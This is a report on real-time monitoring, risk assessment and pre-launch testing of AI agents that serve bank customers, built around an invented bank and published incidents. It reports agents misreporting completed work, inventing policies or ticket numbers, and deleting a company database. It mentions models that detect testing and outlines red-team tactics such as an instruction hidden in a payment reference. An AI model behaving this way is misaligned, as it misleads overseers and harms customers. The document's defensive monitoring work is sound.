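# Real-time monitoring and intervention thresholds for deployed AI agents

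## AI agents that act for consumers, and what it means to monitor them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as payment or account software. Companies use agents to answer customers and, increasingly, to carry out their requests, such as issuing a refund, changing a booking or closing an account. Monitoring an agent means measuring what it does once it is in service, so that someone notices when it harms customers and can step in. The deployer is the company that offers the agent to consumers, whether or not it built the underlying model.

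Intervening at the right moment requires a threshold, which is a value set in advance at which a specified intervention must happen. The intervention can range from blocking one payment to switching the agent off. A consumer outcome is what the customer ends up with, such as a fair price, a correct refund or a contract they understood, and harm here means a bad outcome. An agent can follow every step of a procedure and still leave someone with the wrong amount of money. UK financial regulation similarly describes firms' duties in terms of consumer outcomes.

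A hypothetical bank has a service agent that handles 50,000 conversations a week. The agent can refund up to £200, move payment dates and set up repayment plans. In 100 of those conversations each week, the customer ends up with an outcome that the bank defined as seriously poor in its risk assessment. These are the harmful interactions, and their true share of all interactions, 0.2%, is the base rate.

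### One request, from message to answer

A bank customer writes that her card payment is due three days before payday. She paid a £12 late fee last month because of this, and she wants the due date moved and the fee refunded.

Software around the model combines her message with the bank's instructions and a description of each available tool, and passes the text to the model. The model may first write a plan. Instead of answering her next, it can make a tool call, which is a single request to outside software in a format that the software can execute. The first call fetches her account. The result is added to the earlier text, and the model receives all of it before producing the next step. A second call searches the bank's rules on late fees, a third moves the due date and a fourth issues the £12. The model then writes to her that both things are done. Everything from her first message to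 the last reply, including every tool call, counts as one interaction.

Realistic tasks are often longer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents of product terms and internal rules, and includes 97 customer-service tasks that need 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent cannot look at the bank's database directly and has only what the tools return and what the customer writes.

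In March 2026, the best system that Shi and colleagues tested completed about a quarter of these tasks on a single try. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists a top score of 51.3% on its page for the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. That is fast progress, but the top system still fails about half of the tasks, which are deliberately awkward.

### Why acting differs from answering

A customer can check or ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but when an agent moves a payment date, it has already made the change by the time the customer can check it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, ties the need for live monitoring to the stakes, how easily the action can be reversed and how much freedom the agent has. It lists financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. That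 is a little too strong for a bank refunding its own customer, since the bank can correct a wrong £12 refund the next day. But it cannot so easily undo a rent payment that bounced in the meantime, or the fee the landlord then charged.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 published agent tools, found that tools that change something, rather than read or calculate, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounts for most of that use, so the figure is weak evidence about banks, though the analysis also identified financial transactions as an area of fast growth.

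The risk of error also grows with the number of steps. If each tool call were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a task with nine or ten calls would finish without an error about 91% of the time, and one with 33 calls about 72%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an early misreading tends to cause later errors. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current frontier models on simulated bank work, with eight attempts per model at each task. In a task on credits for returned goods, the agents deducted processing fees when calculating the credits, then charged the same fees again as a separate step. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, across all four models, and in 23 of them the customer ended up $344.20 short. Each action looks reasonable by itself, so a monitor that examined one tool call at a time could easily pass both.

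The same result shows how an agent's errors repeat. Human clerks make different mistakes on different days, but the bank's agent uses the same model and instructions in every conversation. If it misreads the rule on late fees, it is likely to misread it for everyone who asks about a late fee. A fault that affects 1% of conversations reaches 500 customers within the week. Agents also fail at random. All four of Rupawalla's models completed some tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and one model passed 22 of 25 multi-turn tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

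Agents can also misreport their own work. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent told a customer that the bank's claim on a vehicle title "has been released", when it had only asked another department to release it. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test that, for this reason, grades agents on the records they leave behind and ignores how they describe them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) includes 555 customer-management tasks and counts a success only if the agent passes every check set for that task, on its actions and the final records as well as its replies. Sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84%. Monitoring the invented bank's agent through chat transcripts alone would miss this kind of failure.

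These percentages don't predict how often live agents harm people, because the tasks are simulated and deliberately hard, and much of *Bank-World* is commercial banking that no consumer would ask for. The kinds of error do carry over to live agents. The bank's rate of 0.2% is far lower than any of these percentages, but at 50,000 conversations a week it still affects 100 people.

### When a check runs, and what a threshold applies to

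A check is an automated test of a tool call or a whole interaction. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a model trained to sort cases into categories) or a language model acting as judge. A positive result is called a flag, and it may be right or wrong.

A live check runs before an action takes effect and can stop it. In the conversation about the late fee, it would intercept the model's refund request before it reached the payment software and compare the £12 with the fee the customer actually paid. An after-the-fact check runs minutes or days later, perhaps overnight on the day's conversations. It can find and correct a wrong refund but cannot prevent it. Periodic review is slower still. Each month, staff might go through flags, complaints and a selection of conversations to decide whether the agent or the checks need changing, which mostly helps future customers.

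In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the incident in arguing for real-time detection. But a deployer cannot make every check live, because live checks add cost and make the customer wait. Some harm is also invisible at the time. A repayment plan that the customer cannot afford may look ordinary on the day the agent sets it up, and the problem appears only when the customer misses a second or third instalment.

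A threshold can apply to a single action or to a rate across many interactions. The bank's £200 limit is the simplest case of the first kind. The payment software blocks a refund of £201, whatever the conversation was about. For the second kind, the bank might suspend the agent's power to set up repayment plans if it estimates that at least 0.4% of conversations in any week were harmful, and keep it suspended until staff have found the cause.

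A limit on single actions can protect the customer an agent is dealing with if the harm is visible in that one action, but many harms aren't. One wrongly refused £12 refund attracts no attention, so only a count across conversations would reveal a fault that causes 600 of them in a week. By the time the rate changes, however, those customers have already lost out. The count also needs a baseline, which is the level when the agent is working acceptably, because without one nobody can tell whether a rate of 0.4% is alarming or normal.

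### How to judge a check

Suppose the bank runs one check on every conversation, so that its coverage, the share of interactions checked at all, is 100%. (Whether to check everything or only a sample is a decision of its own.) Suppose too that the check flags 80% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. A week then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
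| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 499 | 49,401 | 49,900 |
| Total | 579 | 49,421 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, here 80 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 499 of 49,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 80 of 579, or about 14%.

The check wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, yet roughly six of every seven flags are false alarms because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1. If 2% of conversations were harmful instead of 0.2%, the same check would produce 800 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, for a precision of 62%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a deployer who doesn't know how common harm was in the vendor's test data.

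Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a check that never flags anything classifies 99.8% of this bank's conversations correctly but misses all the harm.

Whether these figures are good enough depends on what a flag triggers. At 14% precision, a rule that froze the account on every flag would wrongly freeze 499 accounts a week. Sending all 579 flagged conversations to staff for review is much easier to defend, although someone has to read them. The bank would still miss the 20 harmful conversations in the unflagged column unless it had another way to find them. The table can include them only because the example is invented. A real deployer has to estimate both its base rate and its recall.

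### Why testing before launch is not enough

Banks need to monitor AI agents after launch because testing beforehand cannot find every fault. The fullest account of why is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as NIST AI 800-4. Its starting point is that a model can respond differently to the same request, so passing a test once does not guarantee that an agent will behave the same way again. Tests before launch also take place mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce how real customers behave or the other systems around the agent. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so these models may behave differently in use.

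Srikumar and Nguyen address the objection that companies should limit what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that limits depend on predicting failures, while monitoring is meant to catch the ones nobody predicted. The bank's £200 cap supports their argument. It costs almost nothing and works every time, but it doesn't prevent an unaffordable repayment plan or a wrongly refused refund, which is a reason to use both limits and monitoring.

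The NIST authors reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and held three workshops in April and May of that year with about 200 outside experts and staff from at least ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the authors did the same with excerpts from the papers. The report is a well-organised record of what practitioners find difficult, but the authors did not test any monitoring method, and their evidence largely predates the agents now in service.

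Out of this material came six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies each to the invented bank.

| Category | What it covers | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are refunds still the right amount? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Do tool calls time out halfway through a task? |
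| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people using it | Do customers understand the plan they agreed to? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Can someone talk the agent into a refund they are not owed? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the agent treat customers in arrears as the rules require? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Do some groups of customers fare worse than others? |

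No single row covers consumer outcomes. A wrong refund falls under functionality, and an explanation that misleads the customer falls under human factors. If a deployer gives each row to a different team, all six teams could report satisfactory figures while nobody counts the 100 customers.

Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology for monitoring are still "nascent". Workshop participants reported that it is often unclear what to monitor and what to do once a monitor finds something odd. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The right frequency of monitoring was also an open question, with one participant asking, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The literature also describes a problem that affects every number in the bank's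 table. To know whether a flag was right, someone must establish what really happened to the customer, and after launch that information is often late, expensive or unavailable.

Srikumar and Nguyen reported in July 2026 that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the scale of current deployments did not yet exist. A bank launching an agent today can borrow categories and vocabulary from NIST, but NIST gives no figure for how much harm is too much. The bank has to work that out from its own products and customers before the agent goes live.

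## What a risk assessment before launch should contain

In a risk assessment, a deployer works out how an agent could harm people and how much of that harm to tolerate, before any customer uses the agent. Each assessment covers one agent in one service. Testing, monitoring and thresholds all depend on the assessment, because the deployer can't count harmful interactions without first defining them.

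The Consumer Duty, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) set of rules on how financial firms treat their customers, offers a ready standard for that definition. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) describes three general rules: a firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four areas, which the FCA calls outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. The guidance predates banks' use of agents that issue refunds, but the Duty applies across all of a firm's activities, so it covers a bank's agent as much as its call centre.

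### Purpose, permissions and customers

The document opens with the agent's purpose, worded narrowly enough to rule out some tasks. "Helping customers with their accounts" is too broad to do this. The invented bank might instead write that its agent corrects credit card fees and helps cardholders who expect trouble with a payment. That wording clearly excludes mortgage advice, so an engineer who is later asked to add a mortgage tool can see that it is out of scope.

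The assessment should next list every tool the agent can call, what each tool can read or change, and up to what limit. The list should describe what the software will execute, regardless of the model's instructions. For example, the bank's refund limit should be listed as £200 because the payment software enforces it. If that limit appeared only in the model's instructions, it should be listed as "unlimited". The list should also include read-only tools, since an agent that can look up an address can also disclose it.

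A bank that buys the agent from a software company is still responsible under the Duty. The Duty applies to firms that materially influence customer outcomes, and the FCA does not count firms that only provide IT systems, so the vendor may fall outside the Duty altogether.

The assessment then describes the customers. People in vulnerable circumstances may have extra needs or suffer more when something goes wrong, and the FCA expects firms to notice when any group gets systematically worse results. It gives the use of AI that embeds bias as an example of bad faith, unless the firm can objectively justify the difference in results. The assessment should list the groups that a text conversation with an agent might serve badly, such as people who write little English, mention a bereavement only in passing, agree to anything to end an unpleasant conversation, or type what a fraudster on the phone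 tells them to.

The mix of customers also differs by permission, which a description of the agent's average customer would hide. Anyone may want a late fee refunded, but almost everyone who asks for a repayment plan is short of money.

### What counts as a poor outcome

A statement such as "customers receive good service" gives nobody anything to check. The bank needs definitions for each product and each stage of the customer's dealings with it, a practice that the regulator praised in the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026). For repayment plans they might look like this:

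| Stage | Good outcome | Poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | The customer hears about every option open to her | The agent only moves her payment date, and the debt keeps growing |
| Agreeing the plan | She knows what she will pay, for how long, and how it affects her credit record | She agrees without knowing that the plan marks her credit record |
| Paying | The instalments leave enough for rent, food and bills | She misses instalments because she could never afford them |
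| Finishing | Collection stops when she has cleared the debt | The bank goes on collecting |

The bank also has to decide where "poor" becomes "seriously poor". Suppose it draws the line at an interaction that leaves a customer at least £10 short of what the bank's own rules entitle them to, makes another of their payments fail, or commits them to instalments they cannot afford. Wrongly refusing to refund a £12 late fee then counts as harm. With a £25 threshold, none of those refusals would count, and the base rate would fall below 0.2% without any customer being better off. The definition also excludes misleading answers that cost the customer nothing. That may be reasonable, but whoever signs the document should know about it.

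Working through the Duty's four outcomes reveals failures specific to agents. The rules on products and services are meant to get products to the people they suit. An agent chooses a tool by comparing the conversation with a short text description of each one. If the description of the repayment-plan tool reads "use when a customer has trouble paying", the agent may put a woman whose salary is only three days late onto a plan that marks her credit record.

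Price and value concerns what customers pay for what they get. A model's output depends on how a request is worded, so if two cardholders with the same payment history each ask for a refund of a £12 fee, the one who writes fluently and insists may get it while the other doesn't. The fluent customer then pays less for the same card. A clerk may also favour such customers, but the agent would do so in every conversation.

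In 2026, Who Gives A Crap, a company that sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer about a price change, and the email contained a typo. The customer wrote back to check. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the company's AI agent confirmed that the subscription would go from 48 rolls at $66.00 to 24 rolls at $69.50. The price was actually rising to $69.50 for the same 48 rolls, an increase of about 5%, while the agent's version more than doubled the price per roll. The company shut the agent down once someone flagged the error. The harm was slight, but the customer was misled despite taking care to check. A bank's agent could harm consumer understanding in the same way, by confirming an error in one of the bank's own letters.

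For consumer support, CX Foundation (2026) describes a Facebook support agent that gave a customer an invented ticket number in April, and people stop chasing once they have a ticket number. The bank's equivalent would be an agent that tells a customer in arrears to expect a call from a colleague when it has no tool for arranging one. The assessment could measure how long a customer who is stuck with a chatbot waits for a person. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), a new Californian rule says that from 1 January businesses must try to put such a customer through within 15 minutes, or call back.

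### How automated service has harmed customers so far

For each bad outcome, the assessment lists the ways the agent could cause it. Published incidents are the easiest source of ideas.

The most cited case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website said that travellers could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied in time, and spent months writing to the airline without getting the discount. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline had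 not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

That chatbot could only talk, and the case is no longer recent, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treats it as the point when companies' legal exposure became clear. Chatbots have continued to invent policies. In 2025 a support bot at Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, made up a limit on how many devices a subscriber could use. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports that customers cancelled their subscriptions over it.

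A much larger case, from 2026, involved a tool that could take action. Meta's AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts could email password reset links. This was not the internal Meta agent that exposed data in March. Attackers requested links for other people's accounts, gave their own email addresses, and received the links. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225 and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Intruders may have been able to read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were protected.

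Sources disagree about what failed. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* describes attackers persuading the chatbot to change the recovery details. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with an AI-generated summary, also describes them tricking the chatbot. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta blames a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account, and maintains that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended". Meta has an interest in this version of events, but it also has the logs. It calls its count of 37 affected Nebraskans an upper bound because some of the logins may have been the owners' own, and the same caution presumably applies to the total.

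A risk assessment doesn't depend much on this dispute, because it covers both the agent and the software around it. Under either explanation, the poor outcome is a stranger taking over the customer's account. The control is a check in which the software that sends the reset link compares the requested address with the one on file. The measure is the number of reset links sent to addresses never associated with the account. Under Meta's design that number should have been zero, so a daily count could have revealed the problem in April.

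### How bad, how many, and whether anyone can undo it

In September 2025 Partnership on AI proposed a framework for deciding how much live failure detection an agent needs, based on stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high if the agent can see personal and financial data, create legal liability through what it writes, or work in a regulated field, and low if it summarises text or schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools, makes long plans and remembers customers between sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed sequence with predefined tools.

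The framework is better at sorting agents than at sorting a single agent's permissions. All three of the bank's permissions count as high stakes because they involve financial data in a regulated industry, and as irreversible because each ends in a transaction or a message. The bank learns that it needs live checks, but not which permission should concern it most.

To rank them, it has to estimate how badly a failure would hurt one customer (severity) and how many customers a fault would affect before anyone noticed it (reach). Reach is a simple product:

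reach = cases per week × share of cases affected × weeks until someone notices

Suppose the agent decides 6,000 refund requests a week, moves 4,000 payment dates and sets up 500 repayment plans, and that a fault in any of these tasks affects one case in ten. If staff notice wrong refund decisions within a week, the fault affects 600 people. Wrong dates are noticed when the next monthly payment falls due, after about four weeks, by which time 1,600 people are affected. Unaffordable plans may be noticed only when customers miss a second instalment, after about eight weeks, by which time 400 people are affected. The repayment tool handles a twelfth as many cases as the refund tool, but its fault affects two-thirds as many customers and harms each of them far more.

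The bank should judge reversibility from the customer's side. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*, the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, but the company recovered its data two days later. The deletion could therefore be classed as reversible, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in the meantime some rental companies could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. These customers had never dealt with the agent, and the recovery on Monday came too late for anyone who had needed a car on Saturday.

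Affordances are the part of the framework that the bank can change by redesign. It could let the agent choose freely among tools when someone asks about a fee, but require it to follow a fixed sequence for repayment plans, in which it collects income and outgoings, calculates what is left, and then offers instalments. However, a fixed sequence works poorly for someone with irregular earnings, and a flexible agent might serve that person better.

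### The completed risk table

The table sets out one poor outcome for each permission. A real assessment would have several.

| | Refund up to £200 | Move a payment date | Set up a repayment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome | A customer who is owed a refund doesn't get it | The payment leaves before payday and another bill bounces | The customer cannot afford the instalments |
| How the agent could cause it | Misreads the rule on late fees | Picks the wrong month, or confirms a change that the software rejected | Overlooks a debt that the customer mentioned |
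| Severity for one customer | Usually under £50 | Bank charges, perhaps late rent | Deeper debt and a worse credit record |
| Reach if one case in ten fails | 600 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Reversibility | Good: the bank can pay the next day | Partial: it can refund its own charges but not the landlord's | Poor |
| Affordance that adds risk | The agent interprets the rule itself | It combines several tool calls | It draws up the plan from free conversation |
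| Control | Fixed software decides whether a standard late fee qualifies | The agent must read the account again before it confirms | A set affordability form, with staff approval if little money is left over |
| Measure | Refusals that staff overturn when they recheck a selection | Failed payments in the five weeks after a change | Missed first or second instalments, compared with plans that staff set up |
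| Who accepts the remaining risk | Head of cards | Head of cards | Director for customers in arrears |

The £200 limit is not listed among the controls because it protects the bank's money. Deployers can easily fill this row with similar safeguards, but they can catch them by asking which poor outcome each control makes less likely.

A measure has to be able to show that the control failed. The share of repayment plans with a completed affordability form is a poor measure, because the form could be complete and wrong. Missed instalments take longer to appear, but they reflect actual payments from the customer's bank account. The rate on the agent's plans needs to be compared with the rate on plans that staff set up, since some people in debt will miss payments however good the plan is. Complaints are also useful, but a customer who believes the agent's wrong answer has no reason to complain.

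Someone has to accept the risk that remains. The FCA expects a firm's board to take full responsibility for the Duty and its senior managers to be accountable for what customers experience. The assessment should therefore name a person, where the table has only job titles. That person should be able to delay the launch, and preferably should not have a bonus that depends on the agent's savings. They should see the risk as a number of customers as well as a percentage, because a rate of 0.2% is easy to approve but means 5,200 customers a year. Before launch that rate is only an estimate, and testing may show that it is far too low. The document should also commit the bank to putting things right for any customers it finds have been harmed, because the Duty requires a firm that has caused harm to take appropriate action, which can include compensation.

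### Changes that reopen the assessment

The assessment describes the agent as it was on the day of signing, so it should list the changes that would make the assessment out of date. A new model may misapply a rule that the old one applied correctly, even if it is better on average. A new tool can combine badly with existing ones. If the bank's agent could change email addresses as well as send reset links, it would have the abilities involved in the Instagram case. Adding one sentence to the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, can matter as much. For example, "Resolve requests without a transfer where possible" might halve the number of distressed customers who reach a person.

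A new customer group is another trigger, and one can appear without any decision by the bank. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected customers' personal AI agents operating in their accounts. The bank's agent could agree a repayment plan with another piece of software, and a definition that depends on what the customer understood would then need rewriting.

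Meta said the fault in the Instagram case lay outside the AI tool. A list of reassessment triggers that covered only changes to the model, tools, prompt and customers might have missed it, so the list should also include changes to any system whose checks the agent relies on. It should include new knowledge too, because the FCA expects firms to reassess a product both when it changes and when their understanding of its effect on customers changes. A run of complaints could change that understanding even if the software stayed the same.

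### How assessments go wrong

Some deployers mistake a general AI policy for a risk assessment. Such a policy might commit the company to fairness, transparency and human oversight in all its uses of AI. It cannot cover details like second instalments or the wording of a tool description, because it also has to apply to the marketing department's image generator. A quick test is to replace the agent's name in the document with another agent's. If every sentence is still true, the document does not assess the risks specific to this agent.

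Another failure is to present activity as outcomes. The bank might report that its agent closes 94% of conversations without a transfer, in three minutes on average, but a conversation in which the agent wrongly refuses a refund also closes quickly and without a transfer. The FCA found firms presenting conversion rates and completed reviews as outcomes. The FCA itself reports with approval that one firm cut its first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes, but this shows only that customers heard back sooner.

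The third common gap is a missing breakdown by customer group. Suppose 5,000 of the bank's 50,000 weekly conversations are with customers in vulnerable circumstances, and 40 of the 100 harmful ones fall among them:

| | Conversations | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerable customers | 5,000 | 40 | 0.80% |
| Other customers | 45,000 | 60 | 0.13% |
| All | 50,000 | 100 | 0.20% |

Vulnerable customers are harmed six times as often, yet the total is the same as if the agent treated everyone alike. The bank has to choose its groups before launch, because it can only count cases by group if it records who belongs to each. This is difficult because many people never tell their bank that they are ill or grieving. Finer divisions also leave fewer cases in each group. If the 40 weekly cases were split evenly between four kinds of vulnerability, each would have ten, and the bank might need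 months of data to tell a real change from chance.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent can take an unexpected action to pursue the goal a bank gave it. The resulting weakness may be hard to spot in real time and can grow as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems. If so, any list of failures drawn up before launch will be incomplete, and a deployer could trust the list too much.

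The Duty does not require a complete list. The FCA defines harm as foreseeable if a prudent firm acting reasonably could have predicted it from what it knew or should have known, and accepts in its guidance that consumers cannot be protected from all harm. According to JD Supra, firms raised the concern during drafting that a duty to "avoid foreseeable harm" could make them liable for events outside their control, and the final version requires them to "avoid causing" it.

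Ignorance is a poor defence, because firms have to collect enough information to act on foreseeable harm. Every published incident also adds to what counts as foreseeable. In 2022 an airline might have argued that it could not have expected its chatbot to give out a non-existent refund policy, but a company launching a support agent now could not argue this. If harm becomes apparent only later, the FCA still expects the firm to act on it from then on.

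The practical reply to Galletti's objection is that the document needs measures and reassessment triggers because its list of causes will have gaps. A measure tied to an outcome detects a problem whatever its cause. Missed instalments will rise whether the agent misjudges incomes, a fraudster steers it, or a tool returns last year's balances, even if the bank anticipated none of these causes.

The bank does need to have thought of an outcome before it can measure it. Some customers will keep up an unaffordable plan by borrowing from another lender, and a count of missed instalments would record them as successes. The bank depends on people who were not looking at the measure to tell it about these customers, such as a debt adviser, a member of staff who notices a pattern, or a journalist. When one of them reports something new, the bank should add it to the table and decide how to measure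 it.

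## Testing before launch and setting the starting figures

Testing before launch finds faults while they are easy to fix and gives the deployer a first estimate of the agent's baseline failure rate. No single kind of test does both well, because safe tests leave out much of what happens in real service and realistic ones put customers at risk. Deployers therefore run several kinds in order, starting with tests that cannot hurt anyone.

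### From scripted cases to live customers

The invented bank begins with scripted cases, in which the customer's messages are fixed and staff have worked out the right result in advance. In one script, a cardholder asks for a refund of a £12 late fee, which the bank's rules entitle her to. Test software then checks whether the refund reached her account. The bank can rerun its scripts after every change to the prompt and quickly find rules the agent has misread. But the scripted messages can't change in response to what the agent writes.

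Developers can test an agent before launch by having a second language model play the customer, as in τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and retail tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the simulator receives a persona and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. Because the conversation can take any direction, simulation reveals faults that take several turns to develop. For example, the agent might forget a debt that the customer mentioned at the start, or set up a repayment plan after she has changed her mind.

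Most simulated customers make ordinary requests. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, staff or outside specialists try to make the agent do harm. A tester might claim to be the account holder's husband, or hide an instruction in a payment reference that the agent will read when it fetches the account. A tester who asked for a reset link to someone else's account could have exposed the Instagram fault before launch. Red teaming produces a list of weaknesses but doesn't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because testers pick cases they expect to go wrong.

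The bank can then test the agent on real customer conversations without exposing customers to it, by running it silently alongside human staff (also called shadow mode). Staff continue to answer the 50,000 weekly conversations. The agent receives a copy of each message with the account data and proposes a reply and any tool calls, which the software records but does not carry out. The bank sees for the first time how the agent handles real wording, untidy account histories and the true mix of requests. It can also compare the agent's decisions on 6,000 refunds a week with those of its staff. If they differ in 5% of cases, someone has to review 300 decisions a week to work out who was right. The agent will sometimes be right. This comparison does not flag cases where the agent and staff made the same mistake.

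Silent running cannot show how customers would respond to the agent, because they are replying to the clerk. If the agent would have asked about rent and the clerk didn't, nobody knows what the customer would have answered. So in the last stage the agent handles a small share of live conversations, perhaps 1%. Customers now react to its replies, its tools change real accounts, and slow harms can appear, such as an instalment that bounces six weeks later.

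### What a clean test proves

An agent that harms one customer in 500 would get through 200 simulated conversations without harming anyone about two times in three, so a clean result from a test of that size is weak evidence that the bank's agent is ready to launch.

The arithmetic is short. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

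95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Two hundred clean conversations therefore rule out only rates above 1.5%, and a rate of 1.5% would mean 750 harmed customers a week. The bank needs about 1,500 clean conversations to show that the rate is below 0.2%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

Even a good agent will often fail such a test. One with a true rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 conversations without a failure. The bank can allow for one or two failures if it runs more conversations:

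| Harmful conversations found | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.2% | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 63,000 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. A team that plans for 1,500 conversations, finds a failure at number 1,400 and carries on to 2,400 has had two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, so a high task completion rate can't hide a poor record on prohibited actions.

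The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Thirty runs of each of 50 scripts make 1,500 conversations, but they give little information about a 51st kind of request. The bank also needs a separate sample for each permission. Repayment plans make up 1% of its conversations, so a test with the same mix would include only 15 of them. Even if the agent handled all 15 without a failure, its failure rate on repayment plans could still be nearly one in five.

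The result also depends on how much of the harm the grading catches. If it catches 80% of harmful conversations, the upper bound on the harm rate after 1,500 conversations with no detected harm is 3 / (0.8 × 1,500), or 0.25%, which is above the limit the bank was trying to prove.

### The same task, eight times running

An agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time will get it right eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8), if the attempts are independent. Researchers write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can throw away seven bad drafts and keep a good one. For an agent serving bank customers, pass^k is more suitable because each customer with the same problem usually gets only one attempt.

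The gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly has been large since researchers began measuring it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try but only 25% eight times in a row. Newer models do better on harder tests, though unevenly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was second, at 46.9%, though it ranked only fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its estimated chance of 20 straight successes was 17.6%.

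GPT-6 Astra must nearly always complete some tasks and usually fail others, because with a 58% chance on every task it would almost never succeed 20 times running. A bank can find such concentrated failures with fewer tests than random ones. For example, two agents might each decide 90% of refund requests correctly. One always fails on joint accounts, which make up a tenth of requests, and the other fails on one request in ten at random. They harm the same number of customers, but a single test on a joint account exposes the first fault, and the bank can then send those requests to staff. The random fault appears in only about one in ten runs of any test script, so the bank needs about 30 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it.

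*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates complaints in five service industries. It ran 100 scenarios five times each with three agent models, and scores varied little between runs. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks models consistently, but an average score can stay the same even if different customers get the bad result in each run.

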